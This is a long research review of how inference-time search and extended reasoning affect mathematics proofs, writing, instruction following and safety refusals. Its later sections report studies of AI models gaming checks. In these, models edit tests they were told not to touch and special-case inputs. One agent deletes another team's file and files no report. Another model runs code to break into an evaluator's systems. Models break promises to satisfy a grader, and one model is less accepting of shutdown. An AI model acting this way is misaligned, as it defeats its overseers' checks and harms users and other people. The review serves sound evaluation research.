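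For the table, the researchers set each rejection threshold using the same proofs they then measured the results on. They also ran a more realistic test on Putnam100, with a threshold based on 100 correct proofs of other problems. The method then rejected 45 of 58 wrong proofs and 2 of 50 correct ones. Whole-proof voting needed such a lenient threshold to avoid rejecting correct proofs that it rejected none of the wrong ones.

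The success formula shows how much reading this would save an expert. Suppose that one proof in ten is right and the verifier accepts 95% of right proofs. With the error rates for research problems, the expert would read about seven accepted proofs for every right one under whole-proof voting, and about five under the new method. With the trained validator's error rate on Putnam100, the expert would read about two. The method therefore saves reading, but at research level most of the proofs it accepts would still be wrong.

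Nie and colleagues also tried stronger models on problems that had no answer key. The system found mistakes in all 11 OpenAI mathematics preprints it reviewed. Experts confirmed the mistakes, but the papers' main conclusions still held. Together with a problem-solving agent, the system proved three open conjectures connected to the Langlands program, a large body of research linking number theory and geometry, and experts confirmed the proofs. It also caught an error that people and 12 rounds of AI review had missed in a paper on another long-standing conjecture.

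These cases are good evidence that a fallible judge can extend search beyond problems with known answers. They don't include a false-alarm rate, so it is hard to say how much expert time the system wasted. Mathematicians also largely agree on what makes a proof valid, so once somebody pointed to a mistake, the experts could settle whether it was real.

Even experts sometimes misjudge proofs. Nie and colleagues re-examined the 42 proofs in Hard2Verify that experts had marked as right and found that five were wrong.

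### Tasks without known answers

Apart from these case studies and the experiment with the gold model, nearly all the evidence for better judges comes from problems with known answers. The researchers needed those answers to measure success and to choose settings such as the number of draws, the value of β or the threshold for rejecting a proof. Training Toshniwal's selector and Nie's validator also required them.

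A new problem doesn't need its own answer key if enough similar problems have one. A mathematician with a new conjecture can use a judge tuned on old proofs, and the case studies suggest that this works. It is much less clear what the judge could be tuned on when the task is to advise Bob about his vote. A panel's ratings are one option, but the methods would then learn to find advice that the panel likes.

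Searching for errors also suits proofs better than advice. One serious error invalidates a proof, so it makes sense to reject any proof that contains one. Advice to Bob can be free of errors and still leave out the school-funding proposal that would have changed his mind. An essay with a serious mistake in one paragraph may be better than one that has no mistakes but says little. On such tasks, a system that looks for errors could remove some bad answers without helping much to find the best one.

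It is also hard to know when to stop searching. Gao and colleagues could see where quality peaked because they had the gold model's scores. Someone using a reward model to choose between drafts of a speech sees only the proxy score, which keeps going up, so it is sensible to keep the search short. In the earlier illustration, ten answers brought 83% of the largest possible improvement. A short search therefore gives up fairly little when good answers are common, but far more when they are rare, as with a proof that a model finds once in 10,000 attempts.

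## Experiments on writing, ideas and instructions that have no automatic check

Long reasoning needs no verifier at inference time, so someone who doesn't trust any judge to pick the best draft of a speech can still have a model think longer before writing one.

In *R²-Write*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared models with and without long reasoning on two writing tests and two mathematics tests. WritingBench has more than 1,200 tasks, from legal and business documents to creative pieces, and a model trained as a critic scores each answer on five criteria. HelloBench covers other kinds of long text, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores the answers. The mathematics tests, MATH-500 and the 2025 AIME, have answer keys. The table shows scores without and with long reasoning.

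| Model | WritingBench | HelloBench | MATH-500 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 78.2 → 79.1 | 79.8 → 80.4 | 88.2 → 97.5 | 24.6 → 73.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 71.2 → 71.8 | 71.9 → 72.2 | 86.8 → 96.4 | 20.9 → 67.3 |
| DeepSeek | 78.8 → 79.0 | 77.4 → 78.0 | 92.2 → 98.8 | 43.9 → 87.5 |

The Qwen3-8B row is the cleanest comparison, because it uses a single model and switches reasoning on or off by changing only the system prompt, the model's standing instructions. The two versions of Qwen3-30B-A3B were trained separately, and the DeepSeek row compares two different models, V3.1 and R1-0528. Still, all three rows show large gains in mathematics and gains of less than one point in writing.

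To look for a cause, Liu and colleagues had another Claude model sort the steps in the models' reasoning into five kinds: checking an answer, backtracking, setting subgoals, working backwards from the goal, and summing up progress. In mathematics, checking and backtracking contributed a lot to reaching right answers. In writing, the models mostly set subgoals, such as deciding what each part of an essay should cover. They rarely checked whether a draft had worked or started again when it hadn't.

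Training for long reasoning may add little to the kind of thinking models use when they write. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) compared reasoning models with ordinary ones from seven model families. The reasoning models corrected themselves in roughly 21% to 55% of their responses, and the ordinary models did so in 3% to 15%. But both groups planned about equally often on MATH-500 and a set of exam questions.

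### Comparing an essay score with an exam score

In relative terms, reasoning raised Qwen3-30B-A3B's AIME score by 200% and its WritingBench score by 1.2%. That doesn't mean reasoning helps mathematics more than 150 times as much as it helps writing.

Unlike a critic's 100-point scale, an AIME score has a natural zero, which is getting no problems right. If the worst essay that any model would plausibly write scores 40, Qwen went from 38.2 points above that to 39.1, a gain of 2.4% instead of 1.2%. Even in mathematics, the percentage gain depends heavily on the test. The same model gained only about 10% on MATH-500, because it was already getting most of those problems right.

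Marking answers as either right or wrong can also make an improvement look bigger. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and one mistake ruins the answer. A model that gets each step right 87% of the time solves 25% of such problems, and one that gets each step right 97% of the time solves 74%. This is almost exactly the gain on AIME. A marker who gave credit for each step, as essay markers usually do for each part of an essay, would record a rise of only ten points, from 87% to 97%.

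A fairer comparison is how much of the distance to a very good score reasoning covers. The obvious target for AIME is 100%. For WritingBench, we can use 85.9, the score of OpenAI's GPT-5, which was the highest of any model in the study. Reasoning took Qwen3-30B-A3B about 65% of the way to the target in mathematics and 12% in writing. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 59% and 4%. By this measure, the gain in mathematics was still roughly five to fifteen times as large as the gain in writing. The comparison probably overstates the gain in writing, because GPT-5 is not a perfect writer.

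The critic's scores might also fail to reflect better writing. They can reflect large differences, though, since Qwen3-8B's score later rose by 12 points after extra training.

### Steps that a model can work through

The gap between mathematics and other tasks is older than the current reasoning models. In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) studied chain-of-thought prompting, which means asking an ordinary model to work step by step before it answers. They collected 1,218 comparisons from 110 papers. Working step by step added an average of 14.2 points on tasks that involve manipulating symbols, 12.3 in mathematics and 6.9 in logic. On all other tasks, the average score rose from 56.1 to 56.8.

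Their own experiments, with 14 models and 20 sets of questions, gave a similar result. On MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions, up to 95% of the gain came from items with an equals sign in the question or the model's response.

However, most of the tasks with no gain were easy to mark, because they were multiple-choice questions about common sense, language or reading and the researchers had the answers. The models still had nothing to check while they were thinking. In a long multiplication, a model can write down each intermediate result and go over it again. One of the common-sense questions asks where on a river you could fill an upright cup on a sunny day. The model has to think of a waterfall, and there is very little to work through.

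Sprague and colleagues found that working step by step mainly helped models carry out calculations, and helped less with deciding what to calculate. Results were better still when the model set up the problem and a conventional program solved it. They also tested one set of tasks with free-form answers, which a model judge scored from 1 to 5. Having the models plan those answers first improved the scores only slightly.

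Differences between subjects support the same conclusion. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1-preview, the company's first model trained for long reasoning, and compared it with GPT-4o on very hard multiple-choice science questions. Accuracy rose from 59.5% to 89.4% in physics, but only from 61.6% to 65.9% in biology. The questions in both subjects had the same format and equally reliable answer keys, and GPT-4o's scores were nearly the same. Physics probably improved more because its questions involve more calculation.

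OpenAI also used human judges instead of an answer key or a model judge. They saw unlabelled answers from o1-preview and GPT-4o to difficult open-ended requests and voted for the one they preferred. They preferred o1-preview by a large margin for data analysis, coding and mathematics, but not for some mainly language tasks. A news summary, *OpenAI Forges Chains of Thought*, identifies "personal writing" as a category where people preferred GPT-4o. The two models differed in more than their reasoning, so the vote can't show that reasoning made the writing worse. But the result makes it less likely that the small gains in *R²-Write* are only a quirk of automatic critics.

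### Following instructions exactly

A writer also has to follow instructions, such as keeping to a word limit or leaving out a topic. Researchers usually study this with instructions that a program can easily check, like "no commas" or "use only lowercase letters". If ease of checking were enough for reasoning to help, reasoning should help with these instructions.

Step-by-step reasoning often doesn't help models follow instructions. In *When Thinking Fails*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested models on IFEval, a set of 541 requests that measures instruction following. Asking models to reason step by step lowered the scores of 13 out of 14 models, and one small Llama model fell from 75% to 59%. Models with built-in reasoning did much better. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 90.6% without reasoning and 90.2% with it. When reasoning caused a failure, the model had often focused on the content and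 broken a simple rule, or had added a helpful comment where the user wanted nothing extra.

In *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, Senthil Kumar (2026) switched reasoning on and off in five Qwen3 models without changing anything else. Reasoning lowered average scores by only 0.6 to 3.5 points, but 10% to 20% of the requests changed from pass to fail or from fail to pass. It raised scores by about 5 points on instructions that required counting or coordinating several parts of the answer, and lowered them by about 8.5 points on instructions about exact form, where one stray comma is a failure. Much of that loss came from changes in the length of the answers, and it shrank to about 2 points when Senthil Kumar compared only answers of similar length.

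He had sorted the instructions into groups after seeing the Qwen results, which could make the split look clearer than it is. But the same groups split the same way in four Hunyuan models from another Chinese company, Tencent, and three of the four did better overall with reasoning. A leaderboard from Scale AI, a company that evaluates models, is also evidence against the idea that reasoning generally makes models worse at following instructions. In 2024, o1-preview came first on its test of precise instruction-following, which included requests for brainstorming and other writing.

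The conflict seems worse when the model must also solve a hard problem. In *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025) added one to three instructions to each of 420 mathematics problems and tested 23 reasoning models on them. The best model followed all of a problem's instructions only 51% of the time. Repeating the instructions at the end of the reasoning raised Qwen3-32B's rate from 44% to 59%, so the models may have lost track of the instructions during long calculations. However, the repetition also lowered Qwen3-32B's mathematics score from 70% to 64%.

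Best-of-n would handle many of these cases easily, because a simple program can pick out a draft without commas. Long reasoning and selecting among finished answers can therefore give very different results on the same checkable task.

Models are worst at following instructions about their own reasoning. In *ReasonIF* (2025), models followed instructions about their final answers 57% of the time, but instructions about how to write their reasoning only 16% of the time. None managed to reason entirely in capital letters. A goal given in a prompt may therefore influence a model's reasoning much less than its final answer.

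### When longer reasoning makes answers worse

Extra reasoning can reduce accuracy even on questions with a single obvious answer. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) designed tasks to elicit this effect. In one, the model is told that it has an apple and an orange, given irrelevant sentences about probabilities, and asked how many fruits it has. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but right only 85% to 90% of the time when it reasoned for longer. Another question resembles the birthday paradox, a well-known probability puzzle, but only asks how many rooms there are. The models tried to apply the puzzle's complicated solution.

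Some of the decline may occur because a confused model both writes more and makes more mistakes. In one version of the experiment, the researchers took five answers to each question and ranked them by length. On questions with five distractions, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70% for its shortest answers to 30% for its longest. When the researchers set the amount of reasoning themselves, R1's decline disappeared but Claude's remained.

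One of the tasks was closer to giving advice. The models had to predict students' grades from facts such as study time, sleep quality and stress. Study time was by far the best predictor, but as some of the models reasoned for longer, they gave more weight to sleep and stress, which sounded relevant but predicted little. The extra reasoning had given them more factors to consider without a way to find out which ones mattered. Showing them a few students with their actual grades provided a way to do this and largely fixed the problem.

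Gema and colleagues chose these tasks to cause models trouble, so they don't represent ordinary use, and standard arithmetic tests showed no such decline. A more recent test, *SyntaxBench* (2026), found similarly mixed results on tasks involving single letters. Reasoning made almost no difference to Google's Gemma 4 31B, which already did nearly perfectly on several of them, and made Qwen3.6-27B worse at recognizing palindromes. A program could mark every answer in both studies, except for some questions Gema and colleagues asked about the models' attitudes. On those questions, longer reasoning reduced how often Claude Sonnet 4 accepted being switched off, from 60% of answers to 47%, and made OpenAI's o3 slightly more likely to accept it. Most of the other attitude questions showed no clear trend.

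### More ideas from more reasoning

The strongest evidence that reasoning helps with an open-ended task comes from scientific brainstorming. For *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity*, Mathur, Boscoboinik and colleagues (2026) wrote 155 questions, such as how to deliver gene-editing machinery into particular kinds of cell. In their benchmark, SciAidanBench, a model answers each question with one idea after another and can see the ideas it has already given. A run ends when an idea is too incoherent or too similar to an earlier one, and the score is the number of acceptable ideas before that point.

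Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged about 18 ideas per question without extended reasoning and between 31 and 35 with it. This is a good comparison because the underlying model was the same. Comparing OpenAI's o3, which scored about 25, with GPT-4o, which scored about 10, is weaker evidence because they are different models. o3 scored nearly the same at low, medium and high reasoning settings, but it also wrote nearly the same amount of reasoning at each, so these scores are little evidence of how it would do if it reasoned for much longer.

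The score measures how long a model can keep producing ideas that pass, not how good those ideas are. An idea passes if a model judge gives it at least 15 out of 100 for coherence and it is different enough from the tested model's earlier ideas. It doesn't have to be new to science or likely to work, so a scientist might well prefer one excellent experiment to 35 passable ones.

Ending the run at the first failure also magnifies small improvements, much as the ten-step problem did. If every idea has the same chance of failing, a score of 18 means about one idea in 19 fails, and a score of 35 means about one in 36 does. Reasoning may therefore have almost doubled the score by preventing only two or three failures per hundred ideas.

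Most of those failures are also easy for the model to catch, since it can compare each new idea with its list and drop repeats. Mathur and colleagues suggest that reasoning helps because models can propose ideas and discard incoherent or repetitive ones before replying. If they are right, brainstorming benefits from reasoning because it includes a small checkable task, avoiding repetition, which determines when the run ends.

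The researchers also had five models each suggest an idea at every step and asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet to choose the most promising one, without telling it how the benchmark kept score. This did better than any single model. Because the method also combined the knowledge of five models and used extra computing, the result doesn't show how much the choosing itself contributed.

### Reasoning about written rules

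Developers want their models to refuse dangerous requests without refusing harmless ones that merely sound dangerous. This takes judgment, but a written policy gives a model something to compare a request with. OpenAI used this in a method called deliberative alignment. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026), a follow-up study, describes a version with three steps:

1. A strong reasoning model receives a request together with the relevant safety rules. It reasons about them and writes an answer.
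2. The developers delete the rules and keep the request, the reasoning and the answer.
3. They train another model on these examples, so that it learns to bring up the relevant rules without having them in front of it.

OpenAI added reinforcement learning after this stage, according to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025).

OpenAI reported that o1-preview did better than GPT-4o on both harmful and harmless requests. It responded safely to difficult harmful requests 93% of the time, compared with 71% for GPT-4o. It also answered more of the harmless requests that looked suspicious, 93% compared with 91% on one test and 98% compared with 92% on another. A model that had only become more cautious would have answered fewer of these. But o1-preview's training differed from GPT-4o's in many other ways, so we can't tell how much of the improvement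 came from thinking about the rules while responding.

A later paper, *Reasoning over Boundaries* (2025), gives some support to that explanation. Models received written rules about both behaviour and safety. Their answers met the standard 51% of the time without reasoning and about 57% with ordinary reasoning. Having the models consider the behaviour rules, then the safety rules, and then everything together raised this to 63%. Although the models had both sets of rules in writing, best-of-n mostly improved behaviour and did little for safety, probably because the reward model that chose the answers gave more weight to content.

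Reasoning without such guidance may do very little for safety. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, gave four open models thousands of harmful and harmless requests. A model's internal state at the first token of its reasoning was usually enough to predict whether it would refuse. The outcome rarely changed after about the first fifth of the reasoning, even when the model went on to write apparent arguments for and against. Switching reasoning on left the decision unchanged for 70% to 97% of the requests. No model improved on both harmful and harmless requests. Three became more willing to help with both, and one became more likely to refuse.

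Deciding early can be reasonable, since many requests are obviously fine or obviously dangerous. The failure to improve on both kinds of request is more worrying. Ri and colleagues also tested several training methods meant to encourage deliberation about safety, but these mostly made models refuse more. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's results, unless the details of the training matter a lot. The models were also probably much smaller than o1-preview. In another study mentioned in the survey, training on simple reasoning made models about as safe as training on more elaborate reasoning, which suggests that the content of the examples may matter more than the length of the reasoning.

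### Teaching a model to revise

The second half of *R²-Write* is based on the idea that if models rarely check their writing because nobody has trained them to, suitable training should make their reasoning more useful. Liu and colleagues accept that some qualities of writing are a matter of taste, but argue that a model judge can still find many faults, such as repetition, wrong facts or a missing part of the request.

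They first had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write a rubric for each task, which is a list of things that a good answer should do. They then produced training examples by having two models work together:

1. A writer model produces a draft.
2. A judge model scores the draft against the rubric and lists its faults.
3. The writer restates those faults as if it had noticed them itself, with phrases like "Wait, I found that…", and revises the draft.
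4. The revision is kept only if its score goes up. The process stops when the score is high enough, or after three rounds at most.

Qwen3-8B learned from about 3,000 of these examples and then went through reinforcement learning on another 5,000 tasks. A judge compared each new answer with a strong reference answer and gave it 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. In the full method, the model could also earn a reward for its reflections. Each reflection counted as +1 if it identified a real fault, proposed a sensible fix and carried the fix through to the final answer. Otherwise it counted as −1. The total reward was

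R = 0.25 × (answer reward) + 0.75 × (average reflection reward),

but only if the answer at least tied with the reference. An answer that lost got nothing, however thoughtful its reflections looked.

The table shows how Qwen3-8B did on WritingBench after different kinds of training.

| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| No extra training | 71.8 |
| Revised answers only, without the reflections | 76.7 |
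| Reinforcement learning only | 78.4 |
| Copying a larger reasoning model | 78.8 |
| Revised answers with the reflections | 80.7 |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 82.2 |
| The same, with a reward for good reflections | 83.8 |

Reinforcement learning alone, without any examples of reflection, produced more than half of the 12-point improvement. This is the best estimate here of what rubric-based rewards add by themselves. The form of the reward made a large difference. The same algorithm reached only 73.4 when the judge scored each answer on its own instead of comparing it with a reference.

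The most useful comparison for understanding long reasoning is between two models trained on the same revised answers. The model trained without the reflections that led to the revisions scored 76.7, and the model trained with them scored 80.7, a gain of 4 points. Before this training, switching reasoning on had raised the same model's score on the same test by 0.6 points. Switching reasoning off in the fully trained model would show how much of its improvement remains.

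It is less certain that readers would notice all 12 points. A model judge supplied the rewards and a model critic gave the final scores, both using lists of criteria, so the trained model may have partly learned to write what such judges score highly. Liu and colleagues asked three experts to review judges' scores for 100 answers, and the experts agreed with about 90% of them. But the experts saw each judge's score and reasons, which made it easier to agree than if they had marked the answers independently. A blind vote among readers, like OpenAI's in 2024, would be more convincing.

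### Whether skill at mathematics carries over

There is little sign that training on mathematics teaches these habits for writing. Qwen3-8B's existing reasoning ability raised its AIME score from 21% to 67% but barely improved its WritingBench score. Learning to revise essays didn't help its mathematics either. After the full training, it scored 65% on AIME, about the same as before.

Mathematics training can make a model worse at following instructions. Fu and colleagues trained small Qwen2.5 models on mathematics problems with automatically checked answers. One 7-billion-parameter model doubled its average mathematics score from 14% to 28%, but the number of test problems on which it followed every instruction fell from 67 to 44 out of 420. This number fell much less for smaller models, in one case by only two problems. When the researchers allowed another model to write longer reasoning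 during training, its mathematics generally improved but it followed fewer instructions.

The reward in these experiments depended on the answer and not on whether the models followed instructions, so the training did not encourage them to keep doing so. A small extra reward for using the markers that separate reasoning from the answer recovered most of the loss in the 7-billion-parameter model, but not in all the others. These were also weak models that followed few instructions to begin with, and developers of commercial models train on many kinds of task at once. Ri and colleagues cite growing evidence from other researchers that reasoning gains extend beyond checkable tasks. Toshniwal's selector learned from mathematics and then chose well among programs, so its skill carried over to a related field.

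The same model gained several times more from reasoning about its writing once it had learned to look for faults and fix them, so the small gains in writing are not an inherent limit of inference-time compute. What a model has practised explains a good part of the gap, but not all of it. Step-by-step work helped more with mathematics even in models from before reasoning training became common, and some questions offer less to work through.

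The developers of the revised Qwen model needed thousands of rubrics, although its users need none. A rubric could easily reward advice to Bob for mentioning the school-funding proposal, but it is much harder to write one that rewards advice for making him better able to decide for himself.

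## Cases where an answer passed the check and missed the request

A rubric that rewards advice for mentioning the school-funding proposal also rewards advice that mentions it in passing and then pushes Bob towards Alice. Such advice would be substitution, where a system satisfies the check instead of the request. Search can produce substitution in two ways. Among thousands of candidates, a few may exploit a flaw in the check by chance, and selection keeps them. A capable model can also work out what the check rewards and aim for that.

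Wrong answers will get past the check by luck unless somebody improves the check or searches less. But a model that tries to pass the check instead of doing what was asked might stop if a user tells it to, or if its developers train it differently.

### Loopholes in scoring programs

Some of the clearest reports of search exploiting a check come from mathematics. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tried Google's AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. In AlphaEvolve, a language model writes variations on the best programs so far, and an evaluator runs and scores them. When the researchers wanted the best possible mathematical object, each program was itself a search method, scored by the best object it found in a fixed time, such as 100 seconds. One program can try millions of objects, so the scoring rule has to withstand far more candidates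 than the language model writes.

Georgiev and colleagues describe a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system exploited flaws in the setup instead of finding real solutions. Some flaws arose because the evaluator checked only certain points when a condition had to hold everywhere. For instance, one of the 67 problems concerns functions that never go below zero. If an evaluator checks only 1,000 points, a function could dip below zero between them and score better than any legitimate function. Other flaws came from relying on cheap, unreliable language models.

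A search that makes small changes and keeps whatever scores higher will move towards such a gap if the best scores are there, even if no part of the system identifies it. A program that exploits the gap then becomes a starting point for the next round, so the search builds on the mistake. The language model is also given earlier programs, so it may have identified some flaws itself. Georgiev and colleagues don't separate these cases.

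The researchers conclude that the evaluator needs careful design, and for some problems they also checked results outside the search. One group of problems asked for small sets of points that contain a line in every direction. They scored each construction at many sizes, which favoured constructions that work in general. Another AI system then derived a formula for the size of the set, and the researchers compared it with the actual sizes. In one case, a third system turned the argument into a proof that the proof checker Lean could verify. The researchers checked the harder proofs, in four and five dimensions, by hand.

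*Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026), a later paper that uses AlphaEvolve, treats designing the score as part of the mathematician's job. In its introductory example, the evaluator rejects malformed answers and can deduct points for numerical instability.

Mathematicians also have proven bounds that can expose a false result, a safeguard that is rare elsewhere. In the problem about functions that never go below zero, they had already proved that the number they wanted lies between 1.28 and about 1.51. A candidate that puts it at 1.2 contradicts a theorem, so it must be exploiting a flaw in the check, but one that puts it at 1.4 could be exploiting the same flaw and would look like a discovery until somebody examined it. No theorem limits how high a speech can score with a reward model, so even an absurdly high score might not raise suspicion.

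### What the tests leave out

A check can also be accurate but cover only part of the request. In its *Research Update* (2025), METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The model passed the original developers' tests, which it couldn't see, in 38% of its runs (±19 percentage points). METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the submissions in full and judged that none was ready to be added to the project.

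Four of the 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had missing or poor documentation, three broke formatting rules, and one still got the core task wrong. METR estimated that passing submissions would need another 26 minutes of human work on average, about a third of the time the original developers took to do such a task from scratch.

Search didn't cause these faults, because the model hadn't seen the tests and METR hadn't used them to choose among attempts. Apart from errors in the core task, most faults were about as common in the four submissions that passed as in the 11 that failed, which suggests that selecting the ones that passed would have given METR more working code with equally bad documentation. That is uneven competence within a single piece of work, but four submissions are too few to rule out something worse.

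A larger study by METR (2026) used actual maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts. Four maintainers from three projects in the benchmark SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 changes that five models had written for 95 issues. They didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change. Because maintainers also reject changes written by people, METR had them review 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. They approved only 68% of these, so METR divided each model's approval rate by 68%.

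After this adjustment, the models still scored 24 points lower under maintainer review than on the benchmark's tests. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points.

Maintainers rejected some changes for poor style and others because they broke something else or didn't fix the reported problem. The second group is closer to substitution, since those changes passed the tests but didn't work. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more of these failed repairs among its passing changes. The later step from Claude 4 Opus to Claude 4.5 Sonnet mostly improved code quality, a part of the request that the tests don't measure.

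METR also estimated that scores based on maintainers' decisions rose about 10 points a year more slowly than test scores. This is direct but weak evidence that the checkable part of a task advances faster. Among models that were the best available when they came out, the difference falls to about 4 points a year, with a standard error of 12. The models also had only one attempt and no feedback, while human developers usually revise their work after a maintainer comments on it. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the quality problems.

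### When the tests contradict the request

When the check and the request agree, a model that follows the check looks the same as one that follows the request. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) separates the two by altering the tests in existing programming benchmarks so that no correct program can pass. In one version, a single expected answer is wrong. A request for a function that recognizes prime numbers, for example, might come with a test that treats 7 as not prime. In the other version, two tests require different results for the same input. The instructions told the models to follow the written description, and to stop and explain if the tests were faulty, so any program that passes has departed from the instructions.

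Each version had 349 tasks from SWE-bench, which involve large projects, and 103 shorter problems from LiveCodeBench. OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks in which one test expected a wrong answer and 54% of those with contradictory tests. It passed only 2.9% of the LiveCodeBench problems in which one test expected a wrong answer. Some models edited the tests after being told not to, and others wrote code that handled the tested inputs as special cases.

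A few of these passes may have been misunderstandings. Claude Opus 4.1 once justified a change that contradicted its task as a way to keep the software compatible with older versions, and Zhong and colleagues couldn't tell whether it had misread the task. When one test is wrong, a model might also treat the description as out of date. That explanation is much weaker when the tests contradict each other. Models also cheated more often on the impossible versions of easier tasks, so cheating wasn't just a last resort on problems that were too hard.

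Milder conflicts between the check and the request occur in ordinary benchmarks. OpenAI points out that developers often write tests to confirm one particular change, so the tests can require details that the task description never mentions. A model trained on many such tasks could learn that guessing these details improves its score.

### Siding with the grader

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, looked for this habit directly. They used four snapshots of OpenAI's o3, taken at different points in a reinforcement-learning run that included no safety training. The method has three steps:

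1. Write thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles and company memos, in which the grader prefers one thing and another party, such as OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite.
2. Train one copy of the model on these documents and another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. Give both copies the same tasks and compare what they do.

If the copies behave alike, the model's behavior doesn't depend on which party wants what. The researchers mostly used trivial preferences, such as single or double quotation marks in code, so that neither choice was better. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later snapshots sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. When the grader wasn't one of the two parties, the results changed much less across snapshots. This makes it less likely that later snapshots had just become better at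 absorbing documents. But the trend was clear on only some of the tasks.

In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then choose between keeping the promise and finishing the job. The late snapshot broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 9% if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an early snapshot, the figures were 40% and 24%. The effect of these beliefs about the grader grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training.

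These snapshots are not the o3 that OpenAI released, and the researchers changed the models' beliefs by training them on false documents, which is unusual. The study also didn't involve extra search. It suggests that training with automatic rewards can teach a model to aim at passing the check. Search at inference then gives the model a check to pass and time to work on passing it. The goal a user states in plain words may compete with a second goal that the model learned during training.

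### How often current models cheat

The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, which compares how often 20 models cheat during ordinary tasks. The share of runs with cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios, was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 1.1% for its cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) gives a figure of 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

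Faisal also describes one of the failures. An agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. Free space went up, as requested. The case resembles Christiano's police force, which improves its figures in a way that harms the people it serves.

Even a cheating rate of 0.8% can matter on hard tasks, for the same reason that a low false acceptance rate can. If the check accepts every cheat, cheats make up about 4% of accepted answers when the model solves the task honestly in 20% of its attempts, and about 89% when it does so in only 0.1%. The difference would be smaller if models cheat less on harder tasks, as Zhong and colleagues found.

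The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found cheating in every model it tested for this behaviour. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* covers hacking exercises with rules about what a model may do. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, GPT-5.4 attempted to cheat in 14.1% of runs, GPT-5.5 in 11.4%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6% and Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1%, with 475 runs per model. AISI treats its rates as lower bounds because the model it used to detect cheating may have missed some cases.

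One exercise had no solution because of a setup error. The model kept trying, and eventually set off a security alert by running code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's systems. When AISI later asked models about their cheating, the models described it as wrong less than half the time.

### More attempts and more agents

No published experiment seems to increase inference-time compute alone and measure how often models game the check. The closest result comes from Zhong and colleagues, who compared a single submission with repeated submissions that included feedback on failed tests. Averaged over their models, repeated submissions raised cheating on the SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests from 33% to 38%, and success on the ordinary tasks from 80% to 83%.

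The increase is smaller than it would be if submissions were independent. With a 33% chance of cheating on each one, ten independent submissions would have led to cheating on about 98% of the tasks. Whether a model cheats therefore seems to depend mostly on the model and the task, and much less on the number of chances it gets within one run. Separate runs might behave differently, since each one starts afresh. The comparison also changed both the number of submissions and the amount of feedback. A better test would keep the feedback the same and give a model the same impossible tasks with budgets of, say, 10,000, 100,000 and a million tokens.

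Cheating can also spread in searches that use many agents at once, if the agents can see each other's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of the agents cheated in the first round, before they had seen anyone else's work. Among agents who had seen a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Most agents still copied the cheat when it was marked as rejected. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

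The best-of-n formula treats the false acceptance rate as fixed, however many answers the user draws. When agents share their work, the rate can rise during the search because each accepted cheat makes the next one more likely. Keeping the agents apart would prevent this, but it would also stop them from building on each other's good ideas. Vaid changed what the agents saw but not how much computing they used, so the result still doesn't show that more computing by itself leads to more cheating.

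### Instructions, better tests and newer models

These problems may well be fixable, and some of the evidence comes from the same studies. On the short problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time with loose instructions, but 1% of the time when a few sentences told it to stop and explain if the tests were wrong. The wording made no clear difference to success on ordinary problems. The drop in cheating supports the claim that people can steer language models with plain words.

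The same strict instructions helped less with o3, lowering its cheating rate on the short problems from more than 85% to 33%. On the larger SWE-bench tasks, stricter wording lowered GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%. Letting models flag a faulty task for a person worked better on those tasks. It lowered GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but lowered Claude Opus 4.1's much less.

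*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested how instructions affect cheating by 22 models on 23 hacking exercises, and examined all 1,518 runs. Without a warning, the models passed 41.5% of the exercises on average but solved only 26.1% honestly. A detailed list of forbidden behaviour, with a threat of automatic failure, reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some exercises by cheating, and four cheated more after a warning. The cheating also shifted from looking up solutions to probing the test system.

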